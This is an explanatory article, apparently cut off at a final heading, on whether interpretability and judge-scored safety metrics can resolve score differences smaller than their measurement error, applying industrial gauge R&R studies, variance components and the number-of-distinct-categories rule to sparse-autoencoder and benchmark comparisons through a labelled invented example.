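# Can interpretability metrics resolve differences smaller than their own measurement error?

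## What interpretability metrics measure and how their scores go wrong

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies which internal quantities in a trained model represent which concepts, and which parts of the network produce which behaviour. Researchers compare their methods using interpretability metrics, which are meant to measure how well a method explains or exposes these inner workings. Safety testers similarly rank models by their benchmark scores. All of these scores carry measurement error, and the differences that decide a ranking are often small.

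The benchmark sae-probes tests sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a widely used interpretability tool. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a mean accuracy of 0.800 on it for one publicly released SAE. Chanin ran the benchmark five times on that same SAE, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and calculated from the scatter that two single-run scores should differ by at least 0.008 before anyone trusts the difference. Chanin advises concluding nothing from a gap of 0.005, though a leaderboard would rank a hypothetical SAE scoring 0.805 above this one.

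### What goes in and what number comes out

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations, and a single entry in that list rarely matches any concept a person would recognise. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list h in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder turns h back into an approximate copy, x̂. In the basic version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, training minimises

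‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. The hope is that each feature ends up matching something meaningful, such as "this text is in French".

The sae-probes benchmark scores an SAE on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, it selects the k features most relevant to the concept, trains a simple classifier (a probe) on only those features, and measures how often the probe labels new text correctly. The SAE's score is its average accuracy across the datasets. Chanin's score of 0.800 is for k = 5.

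A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe produces a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. To test this, they give the model prompts that call for the behaviour, switch off or overwrite everything outside the circuit, and measure how much of the original performance remains. This measurement is the faithfulness score, often expressed as a fraction of the whole model's performance.

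An automated explanation score measures the quality of plain-language descriptions of features. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "names of rivers". A language model acting as a judge then reads the description and a mix of activating passages and random controls, and predicts which passages activate the feature. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. By default, SAEBench, the benchmark suite built by Karvonen and colleagues, samples 1,000 features at random from the SAE, so changing the seed changes both the features sampled and the judge's answers.

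In a judge-scored safety benchmark, the model under test responds to hazardous prompts, a judge labels each response safe or unsafe, and the score is the share of unsafe (or safe) responses. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories, including hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, re-examined a small part of it with 36 prompts, four models and three judges. About 94% of the responses were safe, and most of the variation came from the other 6%, which were borderline cases on which the judges disagreed.

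### The parts of a score

Quality engineers start from an equation that Harkins (2025), in *Making Sense of Gage R&R Analysis*, writes as Y = T + e: the reading is the true value plus an error. The error divides further. Imagine repeating one measurement forever without changing anything. The US standards institute, NIST (1994), defines systematic error as the average of those endless repeats minus the true value, and random error as a single reading minus that average. Engineers usually call the systematic part of an instrument's error its bias. Put the pieces together and the true value and the endless average cancel where they should, which leaves

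score = true value + bias + random error.

With any instrument, averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not bias. A machinist can check for bias by measuring a steel block of certified length. Interpretability researchers mostly have no equivalent reference because, as Chanin notes, nobody knows the true features of a language model.

Random error is easier to estimate. Chanin's five runs had a standard deviation of 0.002, so single runs typically landed about that far from their mean. The variance is the standard deviation squared, here 0.000004. Calculations of measurement error nearly always use variances because, unlike standard deviations, they add when the sources of error are independent. The difference between two SAEs' scores, for example, contains the random error of two runs, so its variance is twice that of one run and its standard deviation is √2 × 0.002, or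 about 0.0028.

The published threshold of 0.008 is higher still, for two reasons. Chanin set it so that two equally good SAEs would differ by that much by chance no more than 5% of the time, and five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Even if the standard deviation were known to be exactly 0.002, multiplying it by 2.77, the factor Chanin gives for that case, would put the threshold at about 0.0055, and a gap of 0.005 would still be below it.

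The standard error is the standard deviation of an average. For n independent runs it equals the single-run standard deviation divided by √n, so Chanin's mean of 0.800 has a standard error of roughly 0.002/√5 ≈ 0.0009 (again derived, not published). Quadrupling the number of runs halves it. But averaging reduces only the errors that vary among the things averaged. Messing points out that adding test items to a benchmark does not reduce the error from the choice of judge or the wording of the prompt, even though the standard error given by the usual formula keeps shrinking. In Messing's applications to safety and to political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included the neglected sources of error.

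### Repeatability, reproducibility, bias and resolution

Repeatability is how closely scores agree when someone measures the same thing again under the same conditions. A language model's answers to identical requests can differ even at temperature zero, the setting at which it should always choose its most probable next word. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) repeatedly sent a judge model byte-identical requests to rank candidates. Next-day replays agreed at 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and missed the pass mark of 0.99 that Zhu and Zhang had fixed in advance. A follow-up found agreement of 0.805 within a day and 0.800 across days, so the overnight wait did not explain the differences. A known cause of such drift is that commercial servers process many users' requests in batches, and the arithmetic changes slightly with the batch.

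When scores vary because of a program's random choices, fixing the seed makes every run give the same score. Karvonen and colleagues required the metrics in SAEBench to be deterministic, presumably in this sense. Fixing the seed helps with debugging, but the score is still only one of many that other seeds would have given.

Reproducibility is how closely scores agree when something that shouldn't affect them changes. In a factory, this is usually the operator. Harkins gives the example of a telescoping bore gauge, which a worker locks inside an engine cylinder, withdraws and measures with a micrometer. Each worker does this a little differently. For a judge model, one such condition is the wording of its prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept one judge model fixed and varied only its prompt, across 400 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and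 six models under test. The measured rate of harmful responses moved by up to 24.2 percentage points. Rewording the prompt without changing the type of instruction moved it by up to 20.1 points, and some models in the middle of the ranking swapped places.

Bias is harder to see because biased readings can agree with one another. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Judges have a well-documented tendency to pick whichever answer comes first. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, warn that using a panel of judges does not remove this bias, because models with overlapping training data may agree for the same wrong reason, and their near-unanimity can then be mistaken for accuracy. When two scores are compared, a bias that shifts both equally drops out of the difference, but a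 bias that favours one contender distorts it, as when one model's answers always appear first.

Whether an error counts as bias or as poor reproducibility also depends on what a study varies. If a laboratory uses only one judge, that judge's leniency is a bias, and repeating the measurement won't reveal it. If the laboratory uses five judges, the same leniency shows up as scatter between the judges' scores, which the laboratory can measure.

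An instrument's resolution is the smallest difference it can distinguish. ASTM (2017), the standards organisation, gives the example of a ruler marked in tenths of an inch, which cannot separate objects that differ by less than a tenth. Similarly, if a benchmark's judge gives each of 400 behaviours a single yes or no, the harmful rate can change only in steps of 0.25 percentage points. In practice, random error tends to obscure differences well above the step size. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, reports ten runs of one judge over 200 instances of each task. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores (the ranges in which the long-run averages plausibly lie) were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. That is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but it is about the size of the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, so *MÖVE*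 advises readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers.

### Two readings of the question

Whether a metric can resolve a difference smaller than its own measurement error depends on which error is meant. If it means the error in comparing one run of each SAE, then such a comparison cannot establish a smaller gap, more or less by definition, because equal SAEs would produce gaps that size too often. On this reading, the rival SAE's score of 0.805 does not establish a real difference.

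The other reading allows a planned set of runs. Averages vary less than single runs, so averaging twenty runs may reveal a gap too small to detect with one. With five seeds for each SAE, Chanin's formula lowers the threshold to about 0.003 (a derived figure that assumes both SAEs are equally noisy), so a gap of 0.005 between the two averages would exceed it. That result would apply only to those two trained SAEs on that benchmark. It would not show that the rival's training recipe is better, because retraining from another seed gives a different SAE.

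A designed set of runs can also fail. Zhu and Zhang had a judge rank candidates, some of which differed by amounts seven orders of magnitude below the noise. They simulated a design with 748,000 calls to the judge, and it met their stability criterion in none of 500 trials.

### Small comparisons and the factory's answer

Interpretability researchers can't ignore small score differences because SAE design, as Chanin describes it, advances by modest changes, such as a new sparsity penalty or activation function. Researchers judge each change by its benchmark scores, and later work builds on the variant that scored best. Small gains compound if the scores rank the variants correctly. Otherwise, researchers put effort into changes that only looked better and overlook real improvements. Such misranking is a realistic possibility, since Karvonen and colleagues remark that automated explanation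 scores have often struggled to distinguish one SAE architecture from another.

Carmakers faced a version of this problem when measuring the dimensions of metal parts. A gauge R&R (repeatability and reproducibility) study measures the same objects repeatedly under several conditions to separate measurement error from real differences. According to Wheeler's *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study* (2021), the approach developed inside General Motors in the 1960s and passed in 1989 to the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade body. Until then, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors had each imposed their own rules on suppliers. The three agreed in 1990 to share one manual, and the first edition appeared that October, according to the foreword to AIAG's *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2002). Wheeler, a statistician, thinks the standard way of collecting the data is sound but the standard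 way of analysing them is not, which matters for anyone who borrows the formulas.

Researchers have only begun to apply industrial gauge methods to model evaluation. Ba and colleagues adapt them to panels of judges, treating test items, judges and changes of prompt as sources of measurement variation. Zhu and Zhang looked for earlier work that used these methods to set a pass mark in language-model evaluation and found none. No one seems to have published a full gauge study of an interpretability metric, so any gauge-style figure for an SAE or a circuit has to come from data that researchers collected for another purpose.

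## How a gauge study separates real differences from measurement error

Suppose a laboratory scores five interpretability methods and gets numbers between 0.66 and 0.74. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the methods and some comes from measurement error, but one score per method isn't enough to tell how much comes from each. A gauge study separates the two by measuring every part under every condition several times (a crossed design). In a factory, three workers might each measure the same ten rods two or three times. *Gage R&R Study (Crossed)*, a white paper from the statistics software maker Minitab, gives roughly those numbers as the usual guideline. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026) recommends sampling the parts at random from the whole range that the process produces, and choosing several workers at random as well.

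Unless every judge model scores every method, one judge might score methods A and B while a more lenient judge scores C, D and E. The second group would then look better, and no later calculation could correct for it. Repeated runs are also needed. If a judge gives method C a surprisingly high score, only running the same judge on method C again can show whether it has a lasting preference for that method or the score was a fluke of one run. For this reason, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of benchmarks scored by judge models, took three readings of every combination.

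Each repeat must also be a new measurement. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeat requests returned a saved copy of an earlier reply, because the service that passed them to the judges stored its answers. If unnoticed, this would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. A fixed random seed can make an interpretability metric look consistent in the same way.

### The model and its four variances

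SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure*, the manual for a statistics package, writes each reading in a gauge study as a sum. With C for condition in place of the factory's operator, it is

y_ijk = μ + P_i + C_j + (PC)_ij + E_ijk

where y_ijk is the k-th reading of part i under condition j, and μ is the overall average. P_i is how far the true value of part i lies from that average. C_j is the amount by which condition j raises or lowers every score, such as the general leniency of one judge. The interaction (PC)_ij is whatever extra a particular condition adds to a particular part, as when one judge likes one method's style of explanation. E_ijk is the error that changes from repeat to repeat.

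The model treats all four terms as independent random draws, each averaging zero, so their variances add. The variance of the true values, σ_p², is the signal. The variances of the other three terms make up the measurement variance:

σ_g² = σ_c² + σ_pc² + σ_e²

In a gauge study, repeatability is σ_e² and reproducibility is σ_c² + σ_pc². The term "reproducibility" can mislead people who move between fields. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) points out that ISO 5725, an international standard on measurement precision, includes repeatability in reproducibility, while gauge studies keep the two separate.

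Analysis of variance (ANOVA) estimates the four variances from four summaries of the data called mean squares. For p parts, c conditions and r repeats, they are:

| Mean square | How to calculate it | What it equals on average |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | c·r × the variance of the parts' averages | σ_e² + r·σ_pc² + c·r·σ_p² |
| Conditions | p·r × the variance of the conditions' averages | σ_e² + r·σ_pc² + p·r·σ_c² |
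| Interaction | r × the sum of squared leftovers ÷ (p−1)(c−1) | σ_e² + r·σ_pc² |
| Repeats | the average variance among repeats of the same combination | σ_e² |

A leftover is the gap between a combination's average score and the score that its part's average and its condition's average would predict together.

The right-hand column looks forbidding, but the logic is simple. Take the first row. Each part's average covers c·r readings, and since every part meets the same conditions, a lenient judge raises all the averages equally and doesn't affect the spread among them. The interaction and the repeat error do affect it, though averaging has shrunk them. So the variance among the parts' averages is σ_p² + σ_pc²/c + σ_e²/(c·r), and multiplying by c·r gives the entry in the table. In other words, noise always makes the parts look more different than they are. The remedy is to subtract the noise,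 working up from the bottom row:

σ_e² = MS_repeats

σ_pc² = (MS_interaction − MS_repeats) / r

σ_c² = (MS_conditions − MS_interaction) / (p·r)

σ_p² = (MS_parts − MS_interaction) / (c·r)

### An invented example: five methods and three judges

In an example with invented numbers, three judges each score five methods twice, giving 30 scores. The methods average 0.659, 0.680, 0.700, 0.720 and 0.741. The judges average 0.687, 0.699 and 0.714, so the third tends to score slightly higher than the others. When the same judge scores the same method again, the two scores typically differ by about 0.02.

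The variance of the five method averages is about 0.00104. Each average comes from six readings, so the mean square for methods is six times that variance, or about 0.0062. The other mean squares follow the same way.

| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 0.0062 | (0.0062 − 0.0006) / 6 | 0.00093 | 0.031 |
| Judges | 0.0018 | (0.0018 − 0.0006) / 10 | 0.00012 | 0.011 |
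| Interaction | 0.0006 | (0.0006 − 0.0002) / 2 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| Repeats | 0.0002 | | 0.0002 | 0.014 |

The last three variances add up to 0.00052, so σ_g is about 0.023, against a σ_p of about 0.031. The error in one score from one judge is about as large as the gap between neighbouring methods. All four variances add up to 0.00145, so the total standard deviation is about 0.038, and σ_g is about 60% of that. By the rule of thumb in Minitab's white paper, anything above 30% is unacceptable. The methods' own standard deviation, σ_p, is 80% of the total. The two percentages don't add up to 100 because standard deviations, unlike variances, don't add. Measurement accounts for 36% of the total variance. Engineers also convert the ratio of σ_p to σ_g into the number of distinct categories, a rough count of the groups that a metric can distinguish.

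Before software made ANOVA easy, factories used a shortcut that workers could calculate by hand. SAS's *Average and Range Method* describes how the shortcut estimates repeatability from the average range within each set of repeats, and reproducibility from the gap between the highest and lowest operator averages. The shortcut has no interaction term. On the variances in the example, it would give a measurement variance of about 0.00036 instead of 0.00052, because it misses most of the interaction. That may do little harm with a micrometer, but the shortcut is a poor choice for judge models, because a judge's bias toward a particular method is the kind of error that changes the ranking.

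### Choosing the parts, conditions and repeats

To run such a study on an interpretability metric, researchers have to decide what plays each role. The table gives one reasonable assignment.

| | Factory | Automated explanation score | Circuit faithfulness score | Judge-scored safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part | A machined rod | An SAE | A circuit | The model under test |
| Condition | The worker | The judge or its prompt | The way of overwriting the rest of the model | The judge or its prompt |
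| Repeat | Measuring again | A new random sample of features | A new random sample of prompts | Asking the judge again |

It is sometimes debatable whether a condition should leave the score unchanged. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) generated and scored explanations of the same SAE features on four bodies of text, including Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. A feature that responds to programming might deserve a different score on each, and counting that difference as measurement error would make σ_g too large. But the scores also differed between the Pile and C4, two general collections of web text, where specialisation is unlikely to explain the difference, so at least some of the variation looks like measurement error.

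σ_p depends on which parts the study includes, so adding two very poor methods would raise it without improving the metric. Narrowing the set can lower it. In Anand's data, differences between systems made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of four question sets once the comparison was limited to current frontier models. JMP's advice to cover the whole range makes sense for a factory that wants to monitor all its output, but researchers who want to compare a new SAE with its closest rivals need a study made up of close rivals.

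### Is training-seed noise part of the error?

SAEs trained by the same recipe from different random seeds vary in score. The hardest decision is whether to count this variation, called training-seed noise, as measurement error. The answer depends on what the researchers want to claim.

If the claim is about one trained SAE, such as one a company has released, its training seed is a fixed property of that SAE, like the exact diameter of one rod. In that case, σ_g should include only the reseed noise from the evaluation and the effect of changing conditions. If the claim is that one recipe is better than another, the part being measured is the recipe, and each trained SAE is just one sample of what its recipe can produce. σ_g should then also include training-seed noise.

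The difference can be large. Suppose the five methods in the invented example are five recipes, each represented by one trained SAE, and retraining would shift a score by a standard deviation of 0.02. The variance of 0.00093 between methods then includes 0.0004 from random variation in training. Counting that as measurement error instead leaves σ_p at about 0.023 and raises σ_g to about 0.030, or 80% of the total standard deviation. Nobody could have detected this from the original 30 scores, because with only one SAE per recipe, the effect of the recipe can't be separated from the effect of the seed.

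A study of recipes therefore has to train several SAEs from each, with different seeds. Seed 1 of recipe A shares only a label with seed 1 of recipe B, so seeds are nested within recipes rather than crossed with them as judges are. The analysis estimates one variance for seeds within recipes instead of separate seed and interaction terms.

Chanin collected data of this kind for four variants of one SAE design, training each with three seeds and scoring each run at nine points, for 108 scores per metric. Chanin then compared the variance between the variants' averages with the variance between seeds and the variance within a training run. This is close to a gauge calculation, but it doesn't subtract the contribution of seed variance to the variance between averages. Because each average covers only three seeds, that contribution is about a third of the seed variance, so the share Chanin assigns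 to the variants is probably somewhat too high.

### Fixed and random conditions

The model above treats the conditions as random, meaning that the three judges represent a larger population of judges that the laboratory might have used. If the laboratory chose these three judges on purpose and intends to always use the same three, the conditions are fixed.

The same data then support different claims, depending on whether the judges are treated as fixed or random. In the invented example, each method's average covers three judges and two repeats. If the judges are fixed, their preferences are part of what the score means, and only the repeat error remains. The standard error of a method's average is then √(0.0002/6), or about 0.006. If the judges are random, a different three would have had different preferences, and adding the interaction raises the standard error to √(0.0002/3 + 0.0002/6)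 = 0.010. (Both figures leave out general leniency, which affects all the methods equally.) The smaller error is appropriate as long as the result isn't taken to apply to judges in general.

Messing treats test items and prompt wordings as random but judge models and temperature settings as fixed, reasoning that people choose a judge deliberately and rarely mean to generalise to a population of models. Even so, Messing's confidence intervals allow for a change of judge. They are therefore too wide for a panel of judges that will never change, and in simulations they contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

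Anand, by contrast, treats judges as a random sample, but it is unclear what population they represent. Anand's panel of nine included three that few researchers would choose: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. With all nine, the highest reliability a single judge could achieve on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, however many questions it scored, was 0.600 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only the six current models, it was 0.798. Both numbers are correct, but a reader needs to know which population of judges the researchers had in mind. For published comparisons, treating judges as a random sample seems the safer default because the next laboratory will probably use a different judge.

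### The same variances in psychology

Psychologists met this problem in exams, where a student's mark depends on which questions came up and who marked the answers. They developed generalizability theory, which uses the same variances as a gauge study but different terms. The part is called the object of measurement, and is usually a person. Each type of condition, such as questions or markers, is called a facet. The true value is called the universe score, which is the average the person would get over all the questions and markers the examiners would accept. A G-study estimates the variances, and a D-study uses them to plan how many questions or markers a future exam needs.

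When each person answers each item once, Stanford AIMS Lab estimates the variance between persons by subtracting the mean square for the interaction from the mean square for persons and dividing the result by the number of items. This is the gauge formula for σ_p² with r = 1. With only one trial per combination, the interaction can't be separated from the repeat error.

A gauge study reports measurement error as a percentage, while generalizability theory usually reports the signal's share of the variance. Generalizability theory also distinguishes relative error, which affects the ranking of the objects, from absolute error, which affects the level of their scores. Gauge studies tend to blur the two. If one judge gives 4s and 5s where another gives 2s and 3s, but both put the models in the same order, there is absolute error but no relative error. In the invented example, one score from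 one judge has a relative error variance of 0.0004 and an absolute error variance of 0.00052. The signal's share is therefore 0.70 when the same judge scores all the methods, and 0.64 when each method gets a different judge. The lower figure is the right one for comparing scores from papers that used different judges.

Researchers using the theory must also specify which objects they are measuring. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023), which applied these coefficients to machine learning earlier, uses test sentences as the objects. Messing's safety analysis similarly treats each pair of prompt and response as an item to be judged. Variation among items then counts as signal, which makes sense if the aim is to label items correctly. Researchers comparing models need to treat the models as the objects, as Anand's study does, because a judge could distinguish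 easy items from hard ones very well and still be unable to distinguish two models.

### How little three judges can tell

The estimates in the invented example are less precise than their two significant figures suggest. Once the overall average is known, only two of the three judges' averages are free to vary, so the estimate of variance between judges is based on two independent pieces of information (degrees of freedom). Taking more repeats doesn't help, because it measures the same three judges more precisely but doesn't increase the number of judges.

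A standard deviation calculated from only a few values is imprecise. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the calculated figure with three values, 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. The same applies to training seeds, so a researcher who trains three SAEs, sees their scores agree closely and concludes that training-seed noise is small could easily be off by a factor of three or more.

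A gauge study with few operators gives an imprecise estimate of how much operators differ. In a real study analysed by SAS, three operators each measured the thermal performance of ten electronic modules three times. The estimated variance between operators is 0.56, with 95% limits of 0.07 and 25.8. The total measurement variance is 1.8, with limits of 1.2 and 27. The upper limits are so high because three operators may, by chance, be much more alike than operators in general.

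For the invented example, SAS's formulas for approximate 95% limits give a range of 0.018 to 0.086 for σ_g and 0.015 to 0.092 for σ_p. σ_g, estimated at 60% of the total standard deviation, could be anything from 23% of it, which would make the metric respectable, to 97%, which would make it almost pure noise. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that only repeatability has an exact interval in such a study. In the example, that interval is much narrower, 0.010 to 0.022 as a standard deviation, because all 15 combinations of method and judge contribute to it.

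Small studies can produce a negative variance estimate, which happens when the mean square for the interaction is smaller than the mean square for repeats. A true variance can't be negative, so Minitab reports zero, according to its *Methods and formulas for gage R&R table in Crossed Gage R&R Study*. The manufacturing review warns that this replacement changes the statistical procedure and that analysts must report it. A reported zero may mean only that the study was too small to find the effect.

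The accuracy of the σ_p estimate also depends on the number of parts. Minitab's statisticians simulated 5,000 gauge studies at each of various sizes and compared the estimated σ_p with the true value. With ten parts, 95% of the estimates fell between about 0.55 and 1.45 times the true value. With five parts and a good gauge, the range was 0.34 to 1.67. Estimating σ_p to within 20% with 90% confidence took about 35 parts, and estimating it to within 10% took about 135. When measuring that many parts is impractical, Minitab suggests estimating the overall variation from a large set of past measurements. Interpretability researchers could use the scores on a public leaderboard in the same way, if they subtract the variation due to measurement error.

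### Has anyone run a gauge study on an AI metric?

A few people have come close to running a gauge study on a metric. *Uncertainty-quantified Pulse Signal Recovery from Facial Video using Regularized Stochastic Interpolants* (2026) reports an ANOVA gauge R&R test by name, on an AI system that estimates a person's pulse from video of their face. The largest variation was between parts, as it should be. However, the test used a single recording, which the researchers picked because they already knew the system handled it accurately. It also examined the system's output, whereas a study of a metric would examine the scoring.

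Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, used tools from psychology and educational testing to examine 16 metrics for machine-written summaries. They proposed measuring stability by scoring the same outputs twice and correlating the two sets of scores. This measures repeatability but not the variation between judges. The gauge-inspired study of judge panels by Ba and colleagues does include that variation, but it is designed to flag individual verdicts that a person should check, so it gives no σ_g for comparing models.

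Anand's study is effectively a gauge study of benchmarks that language models score, though it isn't called one. It crosses systems, questions and judges, with three repeats, for a total of 350,000 judgments, and estimates a separate variance for each source. Its 42 systems exceed Minitab's 35 parts, but they are 14 models under three prompt settings each, so they probably carry less information than 42 unrelated systems would.

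The nearest equivalent for interpretability is a study of automated explanation scores by van der Ben and colleagues. They estimated how much of the variance came from the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model writing the explanations, the wording of the explanations and the SAE architecture. For one metric on the small language model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the architecture for less than 7%. They describe these estimates as approximate because the design was only partly crossed. The study used a single scoring model, so the error doesn't include that model's biases. It also compared only three architectures and two explanation-writing models, so the variance estimates have two degrees of freedom for architecture and one for the explanation-writing model. The random draw is clearly a serious problem for that metric, but the true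 share for architecture could be much larger than estimated.

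## The number of distinct categories a metric can tell apart

Once a gauge study has estimated σ_p and σ_g, engineers usually condense the two into one figure, the number of distinct categories (ndc):

ndc = √2 · σ_p / σ_g

Minitab's *What is the number of distinct categories?* describes the number of distinct categories (ndc) as the number of groups in the data that the measurement system can distinguish. The result is rounded down to a whole number. In the invented example of five methods and three judges, σ_p is 1.34 times σ_g, so ndc is 1.89 before rounding and 1 after. By this measure, the metric can't reliably split the five methods into even two groups.

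### Where the √2 comes from

AIAG defines ndc as the number of 97% confidence intervals that fit side by side, without overlapping, across the variation among the parts. If the true values follow a normal distribution, practically all of them lie within a band 6σ_p wide. A 97% confidence interval for one reading is about 4.24σ_g wide, and 6 ÷ 4.24 is √2. (AIAG gives the definition and the factor of 1.41 but not the division that connects them, so these steps are a reconstruction.)

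Each category is 4.24σ_g wide, which is three times √2σ_g, the standard deviation of the difference between two readings. In the invented example, the width is 0.097. The best and worst methods differ by 0.082, so all five fit into one category.

The number of distinct categories is a strict standard, because two parts can share a category and still differ by more than measurement error would usually produce. If σ_g is known precisely, Chanin's factor of 2.77 puts the threshold for a gap between two single readings at 2.77σ_g, or 0.063 in the example, and the best and worst methods are further apart than that.

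### The rule of five and the error share

In the 2010 edition of its manual, AIAG recommends instruments with a number of distinct categories (ndc) of at least 5 for analysing a process. Two to four categories give only coarse estimates, and one category shows only whether the process is producing acceptable parts. Minitab explains that an engineer can sort parts into high and low with two categories, and into low, middle and high with three. An earlier edition of the AIAG manual was stricter and treated data with fewer than two categories as all noise, according to Hoffa and Laux (2007) in *Gauge R&R*.

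AIAG also sets limits on the error share, r = σ_g/σ_total, which is the 60% figure from the invented example. An r below 10% is generally acceptable, 10% to 30% may be acceptable for some uses, and anything higher is unacceptable. An engineer who checks both r and ndc might think the instrument has passed two tests, but there is only one. Because σ_total² = σ_p² + σ_g², dividing through by σ_g² gives σ_p²/σ_g² = 1/r² − 1, and so

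ndc = √2 · √(1/r² − 1)

An r of 10% always gives an ndc of 14, and an r of 30% always gives 4.5, which rounds down to 4. An ndc of at least 5 requires an r of about 27% or less.

Carrión García and Grisales del Río (2013), in *Number of Distinct Data Categories and Gage Repeatability and Reproducibility*, derive this relationship and call it redundant to require both criteria. They had noticed that people learning the method often asked whether an instrument could pass on ndc and fail on r, and that nobody seemed to find one that did.

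The two sets of limits also contradict each other. An instrument with an ndc of 8 is good by one rule and only conditionally acceptable by the other, while one with an ndc of 3 is conditionally acceptable by the first rule and unacceptable by the second. Carrión García and Grisales del Río tentatively suggest new limits: good below an r of 15%, where ndc is about 10, and unacceptable from 30%. They still find ndc somewhat useful because it gives an idea of what the measurements are good for. That seems fair as long as nobody treats ndc as a second piece of evidence, since a count of groups is easier to picture than a ratio of standard deviations.

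### What ndc means for a ranking

A more direct question for someone reading a leaderboard is how often the better of two methods gets the higher score when the benchmark is run once on each.

Suppose the two methods are random draws from a normal distribution of true values, and the measurement errors are also normal. The true difference between them has a standard deviation of √2σ_p, and the error in that difference has a standard deviation of √2σ_g. Now plot many such pairs on a graph, with the true difference along the horizontal axis and the error along the vertical axis, each in units of its own standard deviation. The points form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction. The benchmark gets the order wrong only when the error points the opposite way from the true difference and is larger. Those cases fill two opposite wedges of the cloud, each with an angle of arctan(σ_g/σ_p).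 The rest of the circle is the chance of a correct order:

P(correct) = 1/2 + arctan(σ_p/σ_g)/π

The chance of putting two items in the right order is about 70% for an ndc of 1, 80% for 2, 86% for 3 and 91% for 5, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The chance of a wrong order is arcsin(r)/π, where r is the error share. This is roughly a third of r when r is small.

The metric in the invented example has an ndc of 1.89 and puts just under 80% of pairs in the right order, almost the same share as a metric with an ndc of 2. Rounding 1.89 down to 1 makes the two metrics look quite different, so researchers would do better to report the unrounded figure. It is also wrong to call a metric "all noise" when it orders about four pairs in five correctly.

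Even a metric with an ndc of 5, the minimum under AIAG's rule, would put about four of the 45 pairs among ten methods in the wrong order after one run of each method.

These figures are averages over random pairs, and methods that are close together are harder to order. If the true gaps in the invented example equal the gaps between the averages, one score per method orders neighbouring methods correctly about 73% of the time and the best and worst methods more than 99% of the time. The formula assumes that each method gets its own randomly chosen judge. If the same judge scores both methods, the judge's general leniency cancels out, and the figure for a random pair rises from 80% to about 82%.

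### A flattering choice of parts

The ndc depends on which parts a study includes, because σ_p does. Suppose researchers add a sixth method to the invented example, a weak baseline that averages 0.500, and the measurement error stays the same. σ_p rises from 0.031 to 0.086, and ndc rises from 1.89 to 5.3. The metric now passes AIAG's rule, but it orders the original five methods no better than before.

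Hoffa and Laux describe how much the choice of parts mattered at Accumold, an Iowa company that moulds tiny plastic components. A customer wanted a step 10 microns high, give or take 2 microns, and Accumold needed an instrument to check it. To test one instrument, two operators measured ten parts twice each. The spread of the measurement error covered less than 15% of the permitted range, half the customer's limit. Yet the instrument resolved only one category, which made it worthless by AIAG's guidance.

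All ten parts came from a single mould cavity at the same time and were so nearly identical that hardly any instrument would have found groups among them. The published figures imply that the instrument's error had a standard deviation of about 0.11 microns and the parts had one of at most 0.16 microns.

Accumold then collected a second sample from all four cavities, covering three months of production. The system it eventually bought resolved up to 74 categories. The wider sample accounts for only part of the increase, since the company had also moved to a more precise version of the machine and begun measuring a second dimension, the distance between two holes. But the error fell only from 15% to 11% of the permitted range, which would raise ndc by about a third, so most of the increase must have come from what Accumold chose to measure.

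A wide enough range of parts can even make the worse of two gauges look better. The training site iSixSigma shows this with simulated data for a fictional maker of exercise weights. One plant's gauge has an error of 1.09 pounds, and an engineer tests it on weights from 30 to 70 pounds. The other plant's gauge has an error of 0.099 pounds, but its engineer tests it only on 50-pound weights. The first gauge scores 20 distinct categories and the second scores 2. On the second engineer's weights, the first gauge would have scored about 0.2.

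One reply to this objection is that ndc should depend on the parts, because whether a metric can separate the methods on a leaderboard depends on those methods as well as the metric. On this view, the mistake is quoting an ndc without saying which parts it covers. AIAG largely agrees. If the sample doesn't represent the production process, AIAG tells engineers to ignore the total variation in the study and use an independent estimate of process variation. It also warns that suppliers may game the test by making parts outside the normal range.

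Reporting σ_g alongside ndc also helps, because adding a weak baseline doesn't increase σ_g. iSixSigma recommends dividing the range of the parts by the number of categories, and concludes that the poorer gauge can reliably separate weights more than 2.06 pounds apart. That threshold is too low, since 2.77σ_g for the same gauge is about 3 pounds. Working from σ_g directly is simpler.

### Wheeler's objection to the percentages

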